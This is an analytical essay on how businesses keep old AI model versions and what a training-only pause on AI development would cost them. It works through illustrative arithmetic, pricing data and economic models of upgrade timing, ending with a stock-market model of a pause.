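A hypothetical market shows how much the measures can differ. It has 100 firms and two models, one old and one new. Sixty firms still use the old model for routine jobs such as reading claims, and each spends $1,000 a month on it. Thirty of those firms also use the new model, mostly for programming, and each spends $10,000 a month on the new model. The other 40 firms use only the new model and spend $6,000 a month each.

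A request to the old model uses 2,000 tokens and costs a tenth of a cent, while a request to the new model uses 10,000 tokens and costs two cents. Requests to the new model are longer because coding tools send long files.

| Monthly measure | Old model | New model | Old model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using it | 60 | 70 | 60% of all firms |
| Requests | 60 million | 27 million | 69% |
| Tokens | 120 billion | 270 billion | 31% |
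| Spending | $60,000 | $540,000 | 10% |

For the same 100 firms in the same month, a monitoring company that counted firms would report that most still run the old model, while a marketplace that ranked models by spending would report that customers have almost stopped using it.

The numbers of firms add up to more than 100 because 30 firms use both models. Another 30 use only the old one, and these most clearly appear not to need anything newer. They make up almost a third of firms but spend only $30,000 a month, which is 5% of the total.

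Suppose spending on the new model doubles over the next year while all 60 firms keep sending the old model as much work as before. The old model's share of spending falls from 10% to about 5%, and a researcher who saw only the shares might conclude that half of the old model's customers had left.

Real prices produce gaps of a similar size. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in which closed models processed about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025. Closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens, and open models averaged $0.23. At those prices, closed models would have accounted for about 97% of spending.

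By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers made up only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, even though customers were using them more than before. If prices had not changed and open models handled the rest, that 23% would have accounted for about 70% of spending. The low share of traffic therefore doesn't mean that customers had abandoned the expensive models.

The July figure also shows how unusual OpenRouter is. In Menlo's survey a year earlier, companies were running only 13% of their AI work on open models, down from 19% six months before. Some of the difference is due to the year between the two figures, but OpenRouter's customers are also much more willing to try a cheap Chinese model than large companies with strict supplier rules are.

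A provider that wants to estimate how many firms a model's retirement would disrupt needs to count every firm that still uses it, including those that send it very little work. Spending is a better guide to the provider's future income. Token counts come closest to showing how much computing the old model uses, though a token takes more computing on a large model than on a small one.

The choice of measure matters most when a provider is about to retire a model. On OpenRouter, the typical version had 2.5% of its peak share of spending left when its developer announced the final shutdown date, a median of 11 months after release. A model can look almost unused by that measure while many customers still depend on it. In the invented market, if spending on the new model kept growing, the old model's share could shrink to a similar level while all 60 firms still sent it their claims every night.

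## What a new version gives a business

A business that moves to a newer model may be able to hand over work the old one couldn't do, pay less for the same work, or get upkeep such as more recent knowledge and fixes for newly found misuse. New abilities usually require a stronger model, but lower prices and upkeep often don't, so a training-only pause would take away only some of these benefits.

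### Work that no earlier model could do

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real projects that professionals had already been paid to do, and counted how often an agent's result was at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

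Suppose a business pays freelancers $200 a project, and running an agent and checking its attempt costs $20 a project. On 100 projects, the October 2025 agent would have cost $2,000 and saved about $500 in freelancer fees, so it would have been sensible for the business to ignore it. Fable 5.2 would also cost $2,000 but save about $8,300.

Before that, data on pinned models would not have shown any of this. A monitoring company records which version handles each request, and this business sent no requests for these projects. If it used AI only to read invoices with an old model, it would have seemed to have no interest in anything newer. If models had stopped improving in October 2025, the business would have missed a net saving of about $6,300 on every 100 projects, and its usage records would not have shown it.

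There is still plenty of work that AI models don't do well enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the group's standard for an employee.

Some businesses could gain new abilities even during a pause, because they aren't using the best model on sale. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each have a success rate of about 21%, so a firm using either could roughly double its success rate on similar projects by switching to Fable 5.2. Better software around a model, or more computing time for each task, might add a little more. The firm needs a stronger model for the projects that still fail.

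### The same work for less money

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's summary of Epoch AI's research, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

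Prices fall fastest for abilities that are new. The cost of matching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach that score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The pattern also varies between tests. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post wrote that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for the person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

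A firm gets almost none of this saving unless it migrates from its pinned version to a different model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one case in its data of a closed model's price changing after release.

Firms that always want the best model don't see a 13-fold fall in cost either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Anthropic has recently made its top models somewhat cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, and Fable 5.2 costs even less.

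#### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell about 5.3-fold a year. For open-weight models alone, it fell 4.6-fold. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and the difference between the two figures gives a rough estimate of how much competition cut profit margins. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.22 for what they call algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result with less computation:

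*1.43 (chips) × 3.22 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3*

These figures are rough. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and on a mathematics test the same method attributes a factor of 2.5 to competition. The algorithmic part also includes both savings that need a newly trained model and savings that don't.

Distillation needs training because a small model has to learn from a large one's examples. Teaching a model to reason more briefly also needs training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share in December. The cost fell only about 3-fold because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher.

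Other savings come from mixture-of-experts models, a new design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold. The real saving is probably smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion weights for every token might give better answers. To replace an existing large model with a mixture-of-experts model, a developer would normally have to train the new one from scratch.

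Better serving software can raise a model's output without any training. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked one open-weight model after its release. On Nvidia's B200 chips, its output rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second for each megawatt of power in about six weeks. The chips and the model stayed the same, so the 1.7-fold gain came from software. Engineers make the easiest improvements soon after a release, so that pace, which would give about a 100-fold gain over a year, is unlikely to last. A two-year-old model has probably had most of those improvements already.

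Chips may now contribute a factor of more than 1.43. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The newer mix of chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of raw computing power.

The table shows which savings could continue under three possible pause rules.

| Source of savings | Limit on very large training runs | Ban on training stronger models | Ban on all training |
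|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Better serving software | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Small distilled models | Continues | Continues, up to the level of today's best | Stops |
| New designs that need a very large run | Stops | Continues if the model is no stronger | Stops |

A pause on all AI research, such as the one Lifland wants, might also stop work on serving software. Even under the milder rules, the fall in prices would probably slow over time, because the price of an ability falls fastest when it is new, and there would be no new abilities. Providers might also keep some of the savings as profit, because they usually pass savings on by releasing a cheaper model, and they would release fewer models during a long pause. Competitors could still force them to cut the prices of existing models.

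Distilled models may not fully replace the models they imitate. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model could match a large one on a science test but fail more often on a firm's own unusual documents.

Some businesses already plan around falling prices. *DragonCrawl* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to test mobile apps. Its developers moved from a small model on their own machines, which cost almost nothing to run, to models from outside vendors. They justified the move by noting that token prices were falling about 10-fold every 6 to 12 months. The first estimate of the new bill was $1.8 million a year, which they cut to about $200,000 with measures such as caching, which saves processed material for reuse. They consider that very good value for an estimated 27 developer-years of saved work.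 On those figures, the switch would have been worthwhile even if prices had never fallen again.

### Keeping an old model useful

A model learns nothing about events after its training data end. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the cutoff for Claude Opus 5 as May 2026, so a firm still using it in 2029 would have a model three years out of date.

Document retrieval makes up for much of an older model's outdated knowledge. A support chatbot that looks up current documents can quote this month's prices even if its model is two years old. Retrieval works best for facts that someone has written down and the software can easily find.

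Search works less well when nobody knows that something needs looking up. A programming model may confidently use a function that a software library has since replaced, and it won't get the new instructions unless something triggers a search. The model may also repeat outdated patterns from its training even after reading the right page. A new subject, such as a programming language invented after the cutoff, could need more explanation than is practical to send with each request.

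Retrieval also costs money. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, adding 20,000 tokens of documentation costs 16 cents a request, or $160 a day for a firm that makes 1,000 requests a day. Caching can reduce this cost when the firm sends the same pages repeatedly.

Providers can often deal with newly found misuse by updating safety systems that run outside a model's weights. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic initially considered a model of this class too dangerous to release. It then released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 doesn't have them, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Fixing misuse this way is harder with open-weight models, because a user who runs the weights can leave out the safety systems.

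Support for new hardware is mostly ordinary engineering. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, each user of AMD's MI355X chips got only one or two tokens a second, too slow to be useful. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers made the model run more than 100 times faster within a month by rewriting the software that ran it. Old models can need the same kind of work when their chips wear out.

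The work can also introduce errors. One of Nvidia's programs for running models was written for an internal size of 4,096, but DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced an error message but didn't add support for the larger size. For more than a week, the program ran with its default settings but gave corrupted answers. A business that moves a pinned open-weight model to new hardware therefore has to retest its answers, even though the weights haven't changed.

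New tools are usually manageable too, because a capable model can often use a tool that a developer describes in the prompt. It will probably make more mistakes than a model trained to use that tool.

### Maintenance training

Some upkeep needs training. Maintenance training is a small run that updates or repairs an existing model without trying to make it more capable. For example, a provider might train a model on a year of recent documents or teach it to resist a newly discovered trick.

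Frontier training, which aims to produce a model stronger than any before it, uses vastly more computation. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, the largest run it knew of when it compiled its figures, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token. Updating a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of new text would therefore take:

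*6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations*

That is about 1/80,000 of the Grok 4 figure. Distilling a small model takes more computation. The same rule gives 6 × 10²³ for a model with 10 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the large model would use additional computation to write the examples.

If a pause banned only single runs above 10²⁵ operations, it would allow both the update and the small model. A limit of 10²³ would still allow the update but block the small model, which would prevent much of the expected fall in prices.

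The way a rule counts computation matters as much as the limit. If it counts everything that has gone into a model since training began, even an afternoon of repairs would break the rule, because a leading model would already be far above 10²⁵. If it counts each run separately, a developer could make a model much stronger through many runs that each stay under the limit. A regulator could limit the total computation added after the pause begins. For a model the size of Grok 4, an allowance of 1% would be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for hundreds of updates like the one above.

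That allowance would also be enough for a good deal of post-training, which can make a model stronger. A regulator that measured only computation couldn't tell a repair from an improvement, so it would probably also have to test the model before and after each update. A fixed limit would also become looser over time. The computation needed to develop a given model falls about threefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is under the limit of 10²⁵.

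### Reading insurance claims

Cheaper future models would save the claims firm little. Processing its 2,000 daily claims on GPT-6 Luna would cost about 90 cents a day, or roughly $330 a year. If the price fell 13-fold, the firm would save about $300 a year, far less than the $40,000 a migration might cost. It may save more by moving from its old model to Luna, but Luna is already available, so that saving doesn't depend on a future release.

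A better model could save more by taking over claims that now go to a person, up to the current total of about 100 a day. Models already on sale could probably handle many of these, and some of the rest may need a phone call to the garage because the form is incomplete. The system also needs little upkeep, since the details the firm needs are on the form itself and staff can describe a new form in the prompt.

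This applies only to reading. The firm might have to wait for a stronger model before it could let software settle small claims unchecked. It might also want to detect damage photographs that customers have faked with AI, in which case its needs would depend partly on how good the fakes become.

### Running a coding agent

A software company has more to lose from a pause. Programmers adopt new models quickly, which suggests that they value the improvements. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a company's next project is still too hard for Fable 5.2, the company would need a stronger model or would have to keep its own programmers on the project.

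Price matters much more here too. If each programmer's agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 in a working day, it costs $48 a day at Fable 5.2's prices, or about $10,600 over 220 working days. A 13-fold fall in price would save the company about $9,700 a year for each programmer. The company could still get much of this saving during a ban on stronger models, through better serving software and small models distilled from Fable 5.2. The saving would be less certain under a ban on all training.

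Keeping models up to date would become a problem in a long pause. Code libraries change constantly, and retrieval would make up for only some of the model's outdated knowledge. Maintenance training could do more, if the pause allowed it. Library authors might also keep old functions working longer if they knew most coding agents still used them.

### Defending a company network

A company defending its network has to consider attackers' models as well as its own. Suppose its software contains 100 unknown flaws, and the company uses today's best model to find and fix 60 of them. Attackers with the same model would mostly find those same 60, which are already fixed. If they get a stronger model that finds 80, they have about 20 ways in, even though the company's own model is as good as ever. Real models don't find flaws in such a neat order, but the company's safety still depends on how its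 model compares with the attackers'.

Models already seem to find software flaws in large numbers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of these flaws had jumped after Claude Mythos. Disclosure helps defenders who install the fixes quickly, but attackers can also use it to find targets. The effect on attacks was less clear. In October, Stewart (2026) linked in *The Epoch Brief* to Epoch data showing that cyber incidents had been flat since Fable 5.

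If a pause bound every developer and they all complied, attackers wouldn't get a model stronger than today's best. Neither the company nor attackers could use a better model to find the last 40 flaws. The company's position could still get worse for a while. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. If developers could still train models up to today's best level, open-weight models could catch up during the pause, and attackers could run them without a provider's safeguards. The company would need to use the best existing model to fix what it can before open-weight models catch up.

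Access to existing models would matter a great deal during a pause in training new ones. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. A company that gets approval could use Mythos to improve its defences during the pause.

A pause that bound only some developers would be much worse for this company. If American developers stopped and others continued, for instance, attackers could switch to the newer foreign models. The company could switch too, unless the law or its own security rules prevented it from sending details of its network to a foreign provider. In that case, it would be using a model that finds 60 flaws against attackers whose model finds 80. It would face much the same danger if a developer secretly broke a universal pause, and it might not know until an attack succeeded.

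The table assumes that a pause bans stronger models but allows distillation and maintenance training. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

| Workload | What a stronger model would add | What could still improve during the pause | Loss without stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading insurance claims | Fewer claims for people to check | Price, though the saving is tiny; support for new forms | Low |
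| Coding agent | Projects that today's models can't complete | Price; knowledge of new libraries | High |
| Network defence, pause binds everyone | Flaws that neither side can find today | Use of the best existing models; faster fixes | Moderate |
| Network defence, pause binds some developers | Protection against attackers with newer models | The same, but attackers' models also get stronger | High |

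## What pinning can and cannot prove

Many businesses keep old model versions running, which makes it tempting to conclude that a training-only pause would do them little harm. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many businesses keep using old versions after better ones go on sale.
2. They do so because the old versions are good enough for the work.
3. A business whose version is good enough loses little if no better one arrives.
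4. A training-only pause would therefore cost business users little.

There is good evidence that businesses keep using old model versions, although a firm counts as a user of an old model even if it uses that model for very little of its work. It is much harder to establish why businesses keep old versions and what they would lose if no better model were released.

### The two losses as formulas

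The value of a model here means what it is worth to one workload, after running costs, over the time the firm would use it. A firm's dependence on existing models is then:

*loss from withdrawal = value of old model − value of best fallback*

Its upgrade dependence is:

*loss from non-arrival = value of new model − value of old model − migration cost*

If the loss from non-arrival comes out negative, it counts as zero, because the firm wouldn't have moved to the new model anyway.

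If providers withdrew every model that can read insurance claims, the claims firm would need people to type in the 1,900 claims a day that its software now handles alone. At five minutes a claim, that would take about 20 full-time clerks. At $4,000 a month each, they would cost the firm about $960,000 a year.

If the provider withdrew only the pinned version, the firm could switch to the newer model from the earlier example. Migration would cost $40,000 and save $3,000 a month, or $36,000 over 12 months, so the firm would lose $4,000. If the newer model had never come out, the firm would have lost nothing, since it had already decided not to move.

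An outsider sees only that the firm stays on its old version. If the firm has compared the two models sensibly, the outsider can conclude that the newer one's extra value is less than the cost of moving. That extra value could be $39,000 or nothing. The outsider learns nothing about the loss from withdrawal, which could be $4,000 or $960,000 depending on what other models are for sale.

This limit on the extra value applies only to reading claims with models that exist today, whereas a pause would stop models that nobody has built yet. A firm that turns down a saving of $3,000 a month might accept one of $10,000.

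### Other reasons for staying on an old version

Migration costs can hide a large gain from upgrading. A bank that would have to spend $40,000 on migration and $50,000 on validation might keep its old model even if the new one would bring a benefit of $85,000, because switching would cost $90,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers who use a model heavily can recover the cost of switching within weeks, while light users may never recover it. A small firm may therefore keep an old model more because of the firm's size than because of the model's quality.

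But if migrating costs so much that the firm will never collect the gain, it loses nothing from a pause. That is why the formula subtracts the migration cost.

The reply works only until the old version retires. The firm then has to pay for a migration with or without a pause, so the comparison depends only on how much better the replacement would have been without the pause. Suppose the claims firm's version retires in two years, and each year brings a model that saves another $3,000 a month. Without a pause, the firm would move to a model that saves $9,000 a month, instead of today's best, which saves $3,000. The pause would cost it nothing for two years and $6,000 a month after that. A firm can therefore spend nearly all its time on old versions and still get, a few years late, much of the benefit of new ones.

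A company can also seem to have chosen an older model when it has only neglected to review newer ones. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, gives a company's programmers a base model if the company hasn't yet approved any others in its internal review. According to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), the base model for business customers was GPT-4.1 until May 17, 2026, when that model was 13 months old. Some of the companies using it may have decided that it was good enough, while others may not have finished, or started, a review. Price could also have played a part, because requests to GPT-4.1 didn't count towards a customer's allowance of premium requests and requests to its replacement did.

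A defender of the argument could answer that a firm that never looks at new models wouldn't have used the next ones either. If the gain were large, a manager or salesperson would presumably have pointed it out. This is plausible for very large gains, but Verint missed a moderate one until its model's retirement forced it to look for a replacement.

Suppliers also upgrade customers who do nothing. GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* explains that the company turns on each new base model for every business account within 60 days of naming it. A firm that had ignored new models for a year would have received GPT-5.3-Codex this way. A pause would eventually end these automatic upgrades.

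Some companies want a version to stay the same while they review it. GitHub (2026) promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex available for 12 months from its launch, until February 4, 2027, so that companies would have time for security and safety reviews. A company that stays on it for the full year may want its successor as soon as the reviewers approve one. Still, the wait is some evidence, though weak, that the company doesn't urgently need the successor. A company losing $100,000 a month without it would probably review it faster, unless the law determined how long the review took.

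### From one workload to the whole firm

Even if an old version is good enough for reading claims, the same firm may buy the newest model for programming. Counting workloads instead of firms would fix this problem, but it would support only the narrower conclusion that a pause would do little harm to the pinned workloads. It would not show how much a pause would harm the rest.

Work that no model does yet is harder to account for, because it doesn't appear in usage records. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. An estimate of the losses from a pause based on customers' usage that January would have given programming far too little weight. The growth in tokens overstates the growth in useful work, since coding agents read a great deal of text for each task. Some of the growth in useful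 work would have happened with the models of early 2025 and better tools, but probably not all of it.

A policymaker has reason to discount the unseen benefits of future models, perhaps heavily, because some of the hoped-for uses will never work and businesses haven't yet found all the uses of the models they have. But those reasons don't justify setting the benefits at zero, as an estimate based only on current workloads does.

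Firms may also be spending money now because they expect better models later. Suppose the claims firm has spent $60,000 on software to settle small claims automatically. Today's best model makes too many mistakes for the firm to use the software, but the firm expects next year's model to be good enough. It still reads claims with its two-year-old version. A long pause would leave the firm with software it can't use, and no one could have seen that risk from its usage records.

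The firm took a risk, and next year's model might have disappointed it anyway. A pause announced well in advance would also give firms time to stop making such investments. Their losses would then be limited mostly to the money they had already spent and whatever they would have earned if those investments had succeeded.

### How a pause would change the decision to stay

Expecting better models can also make a firm put off upgrading. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that the best time to adopt a technology depends heavily on how soon buyers expect improvements and how large they expect those to be. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021), which quotes him, adds that a firm may avoid today's best technology for fear of committing itself to methods that will soon be outdated. Weiss (1994) tested a model of such buyers and found empirical support for Rosenberg's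 argument.

The claims firm's decision not to upgrade depended on this kind of expectation, because it assumed it would use the new model for only 12 months before moving to a better one. If a pause kept that model the newest for 36 months, the $3,000 monthly saving would total $108,000, well above the $40,000 migration cost, and the firm would upgrade. It would need just over 13 months of use to cover that cost, or 14 if it also allowed $2,000 for regressions.

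The firm therefore pins its model partly because new ones are released so quickly. A long pause would end the pin but wouldn't necessarily leave the firm better off. The table compares the firm's options over three years, leaving out regressions. Without a pause, a second model arrives after a year and saves a further $3,000 a month.

| Plan over 36 months | Savings | Migration cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
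| No pause: move now and again in a year | $180,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| No pause: wait a year, then move | $144,000 | $40,000 | $104,000 |
| Pause: move now | $108,000 | $40,000 | $68,000 |
| Pause: never move | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a pause, the firm does best by keeping its old version for a year and then moving. A third model after two years, saving another $3,000 a month, wouldn't change this, because the last year's extra savings wouldn't cover another migration. With a pause, the firm does best by moving now, but it ends up $36,000 worse off than it would without the pause. An observer today would see a firm with an old model and no interest in the new one. Yet the firm depends on upgrades, because it is waiting for a better model.

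A firm that keeps an old version because it has no use for a better one would lose nothing in the same pause, but an outside observer could not tell the two firms apart.

A pause would have this effect only if firms expected it to last. The claims firm wouldn't spend $40,000 because of a six-month pause, and it would also hesitate if the provider might retire the new version within a year. Firms with large bills would have another reason to wait if cheaper distilled models kept coming out, as they could, though price hardly matters for reading claims.

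We also cannot assume that faster releases always make firms wait longer. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, modelled a firm deciding when to upgrade as better technology arrives from time to time. They found that the firm should buy the best available technology once the gap between it and the firm's own is large enough. They also claimed that faster progress makes the firm wait for a larger gap, but Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof.

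Changing one of the claims firm's figures reverses the result. Suppose the first migration produces a good test set, which cuts the cost of the second from $40,000 to $15,000. Migrating now and again a year later would then bring in $125,000, compared with $104,000 for waiting. If repeat migrations are cheap enough, the firm should upgrade now even though another release is coming.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to adopt AI at all. In the paper's model, a company can install a full system now, run a small pilot or wait. The best choice depends on how much later progress the installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. In one example, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as useful. If the system captures 20% of that improvement, installing it now is worth −0.098 in the model's units, compared with 0.014 for waiting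 and 0.117 for a pilot. If it captures 80%, installing it now is worth 0.358 and is clearly the best choice.

Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the figures are illustrative, not measured. But the example gives another reason to be cautious about usage records. Even if two companies expect the same progress and value AI equally, one can hold back while the other commits because their software differs.

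### What fast upgrading can and cannot prove

Many businesses move to new versions quickly, but this behaviour also has several possible causes. It does not by itself prove that they value the improvements or that a pause would harm them much.

Some upgrades are forced. On May 1, 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) gave Copilot customers a month to stop using GPT-5.2 and suggested GPT-5.5, though OpenAI had not set a date for retiring GPT-5.2 from its own API. A company that switched that month might look eager for the newest model when it had only followed the notice. Defaults can give the same false impression, as with the companies that got GPT-5.3-Codex automatically.

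Others upgrade to save money, and a pause would leave some of those savings available. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate how ability and price affect a model's share of use on OpenRouter. At the same price, a model about a year of progress ahead gets roughly 15 times the share. Halving a model's price raises its share by only about 60% in their main estimate. That estimate may be too low, because expensive models can have advantages that benchmarks miss. In their highest alternative estimate, halving the price quadruples the share. Better work therefore seems to be a large part of why OpenRouter's customers switch, though it isn't clear how much of the rest is price. The effect of ability was strongest in programming, so it may be weaker for a typical business.

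Firms upgrade voluntarily and value the upgrades, but part of that value comes from getting ahead of competitors. A pause that froze all firms together would remove that reason to upgrade.

Suppose the claims firm has one competitor of the same size, and insurers prefer the faster one. An upgrade saves a firm $1,000 a month in staff time. If only one firm upgrades, that firm also takes $4,000 a month in profit from the other. The table shows the change in the claims firm's monthly profit, before migration costs.

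| | Competitor stays | Competitor upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Claims firm stays | $0 | −$4,000 |
| Claims firm upgrades | +$5,000 | +$1,000 |

Upgrading makes the claims firm $5,000 a month better off than keeping the old model, whatever the competitor does. That is $60,000 over 12 months, so both firms would pay $40,000 to migrate. But once both have upgraded, neither has an advantage, and each has spent $40,000 to save $12,000. Each would have been $28,000 better off if no better model had arrived. An economist who measured how much these firms would pay for an upgrade would conclude that a pause would hurt them badly, when it would help them.

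However, the insurers and their customers would miss out on faster claims. When firms compete, they often spend money to keep up, and customers get much of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues compared these effects for companies that sell AI models. Under their pricing assumptions, the profit a developer takes from rivals by improving its model is about three-quarters of the benefit its customers get without paying for it. The ratio could be very different for claims firms, but it is a reason not to treat upgrades driven by rivalry as waste.

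Rivalry would weaken only if the pause covered all the competitors. Even then, a firm on a two-year-old version would have to worry about a competitor moving to today's best model. Tewari's model accounts for this pressure by reducing the value of waiting when a delay would lose the company customers or access to data. It doesn't cover how several competing companies would respond to one another or include an estimate of how large the reduction is in practice.

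### Observations that would separate the explanations

Usage records can't show why a firm stays on an old version, but its response to a change in circumstances could.

| Change | Firm whose old version is good enough | Firm with another reason for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pays for the migration | Has little reason to move | Moves if the cost was holding it back |
| Someone tests the new model on the firm's own work and shows it the results | Has little reason to move | Moves if it had never looked |
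| Providers announce that no stronger model will come out for three years | Has little reason to move | Moves if it was waiting for a later model |

A provider could run the first two as experiments. Well before any retirement date, it could offer free engineering help to a random selection of customers on an old version and see whether they upgraded more often than the others. If most of those offered help stayed on the old version, that would be much better evidence that it suffices than any count of its users.

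Old data may already contain a natural version of the third test, because new models don't come out at a steady rate for every kind of work. If firms are waiting for something better, more of them should upgrade when the last release was long ago and nobody has announced another.

There has been a real test of whether customers will pay for continued access to an old model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has let customers keep some models for a while after announcing their retirement, at a higher price. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* calls this period "public extended access" and gives its usual minimum as three months. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these terms at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the standard price that AWS gives for Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model.

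At those prices, the claims firm would pay $54 a day to stay on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $27 a day to use Sonnet 5, so staying for three months would cost about $2,400 extra. If the firm paid, that would show the delay was worth at least that much to it. It might think the old model is better for its work, or it might want the new one but need time to finish testing. Customers who kept paying for years after testing the replacement would give much clearer evidence. But their payments would still only measure what they would lose if the old model went away, not what they would lose if better models stopped arriving.

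AWS doesn't appear to have published how many customers paid extra for extended access. The chance to find out may also be disappearing, because AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched from September 7, 2026, doesn't mention extended access at a higher price, though it still allows private arrangements between a customer and a provider.

Voluntary moves are the most useful evidence of fast upgrading. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the typical version has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter by the time its developer announces its retirement, so retirement can't explain most of the early shift to newer models. A better measure would follow individual workloads and count how many moved entirely to a new version before any retirement notice, because an old model's share can also fall when customers keep using it and add another. Kim's study of public software can't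 provide this count because it deliberately leaves out most of the projects that moved early.

Rivalry is the hardest motive to isolate. Researchers could compare similar work inside and outside competitive markets, such as document reading at private insurers and at a public agency. If the insurers upgraded much sooner, rivalry might be the reason, but so might the agency's slower purchasing process. Comparing two workloads within one company would avoid that problem. If a company upgrades its customer-facing chatbot within weeks but leaves an equally demanding internal one on the old version for a year, fear of losing customers is a likely explanation.

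## What a training-only pause would cost business users

AI companies, their investors and the businesses that use AI would all lose money in a training-only pause. Estimates for the whole economy tend to be about share prices and sales, so readers can easily mistake one group's losses for another's.

### A model of the stock market

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect the stock market. He owns shares in AI-related companies and wanted to predict how much he might lose and how strongly politicians would oppose a pause.

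In his scenario, an international agency begins a two-year pause at the start of 2028. It restricts every data centre above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unregulated rate. A training-only pause with no rules afterwards would be milder than this scenario.

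One of the model's inputs, "training dependence", measures how much of AI's near-term economic value depends on new frontier training runs. This is in effect upgrade dependence for the whole economy. A low number means most of the value comes from using and refining existing models. The table shows the immediate fall in the S&P 500 and in the share prices of five big cloud companies.

| Training dependence | S&P 500 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle |
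|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −22.2% | −26.3% |
| 0.5 | −27.8% | −34.1% |
| 0.8 | −31.2% | −38.9% |

McCluskey's main estimate uses 0.5, which he assumed rather than measured. More than tripling this input adds only nine points to the fall in the index.

The length of the pause makes little difference. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. The rules that follow the pause matter more, with the index falling 24.5% if regulators later allow three-quarters of normal progress and 30.3% if they allow less than a third. Much of the modelled loss therefore seems to come from what investors expect in the 2030s. Some of it also comes from a brief panic that McCluskey assumes, and after a year the index is down 17.6%.

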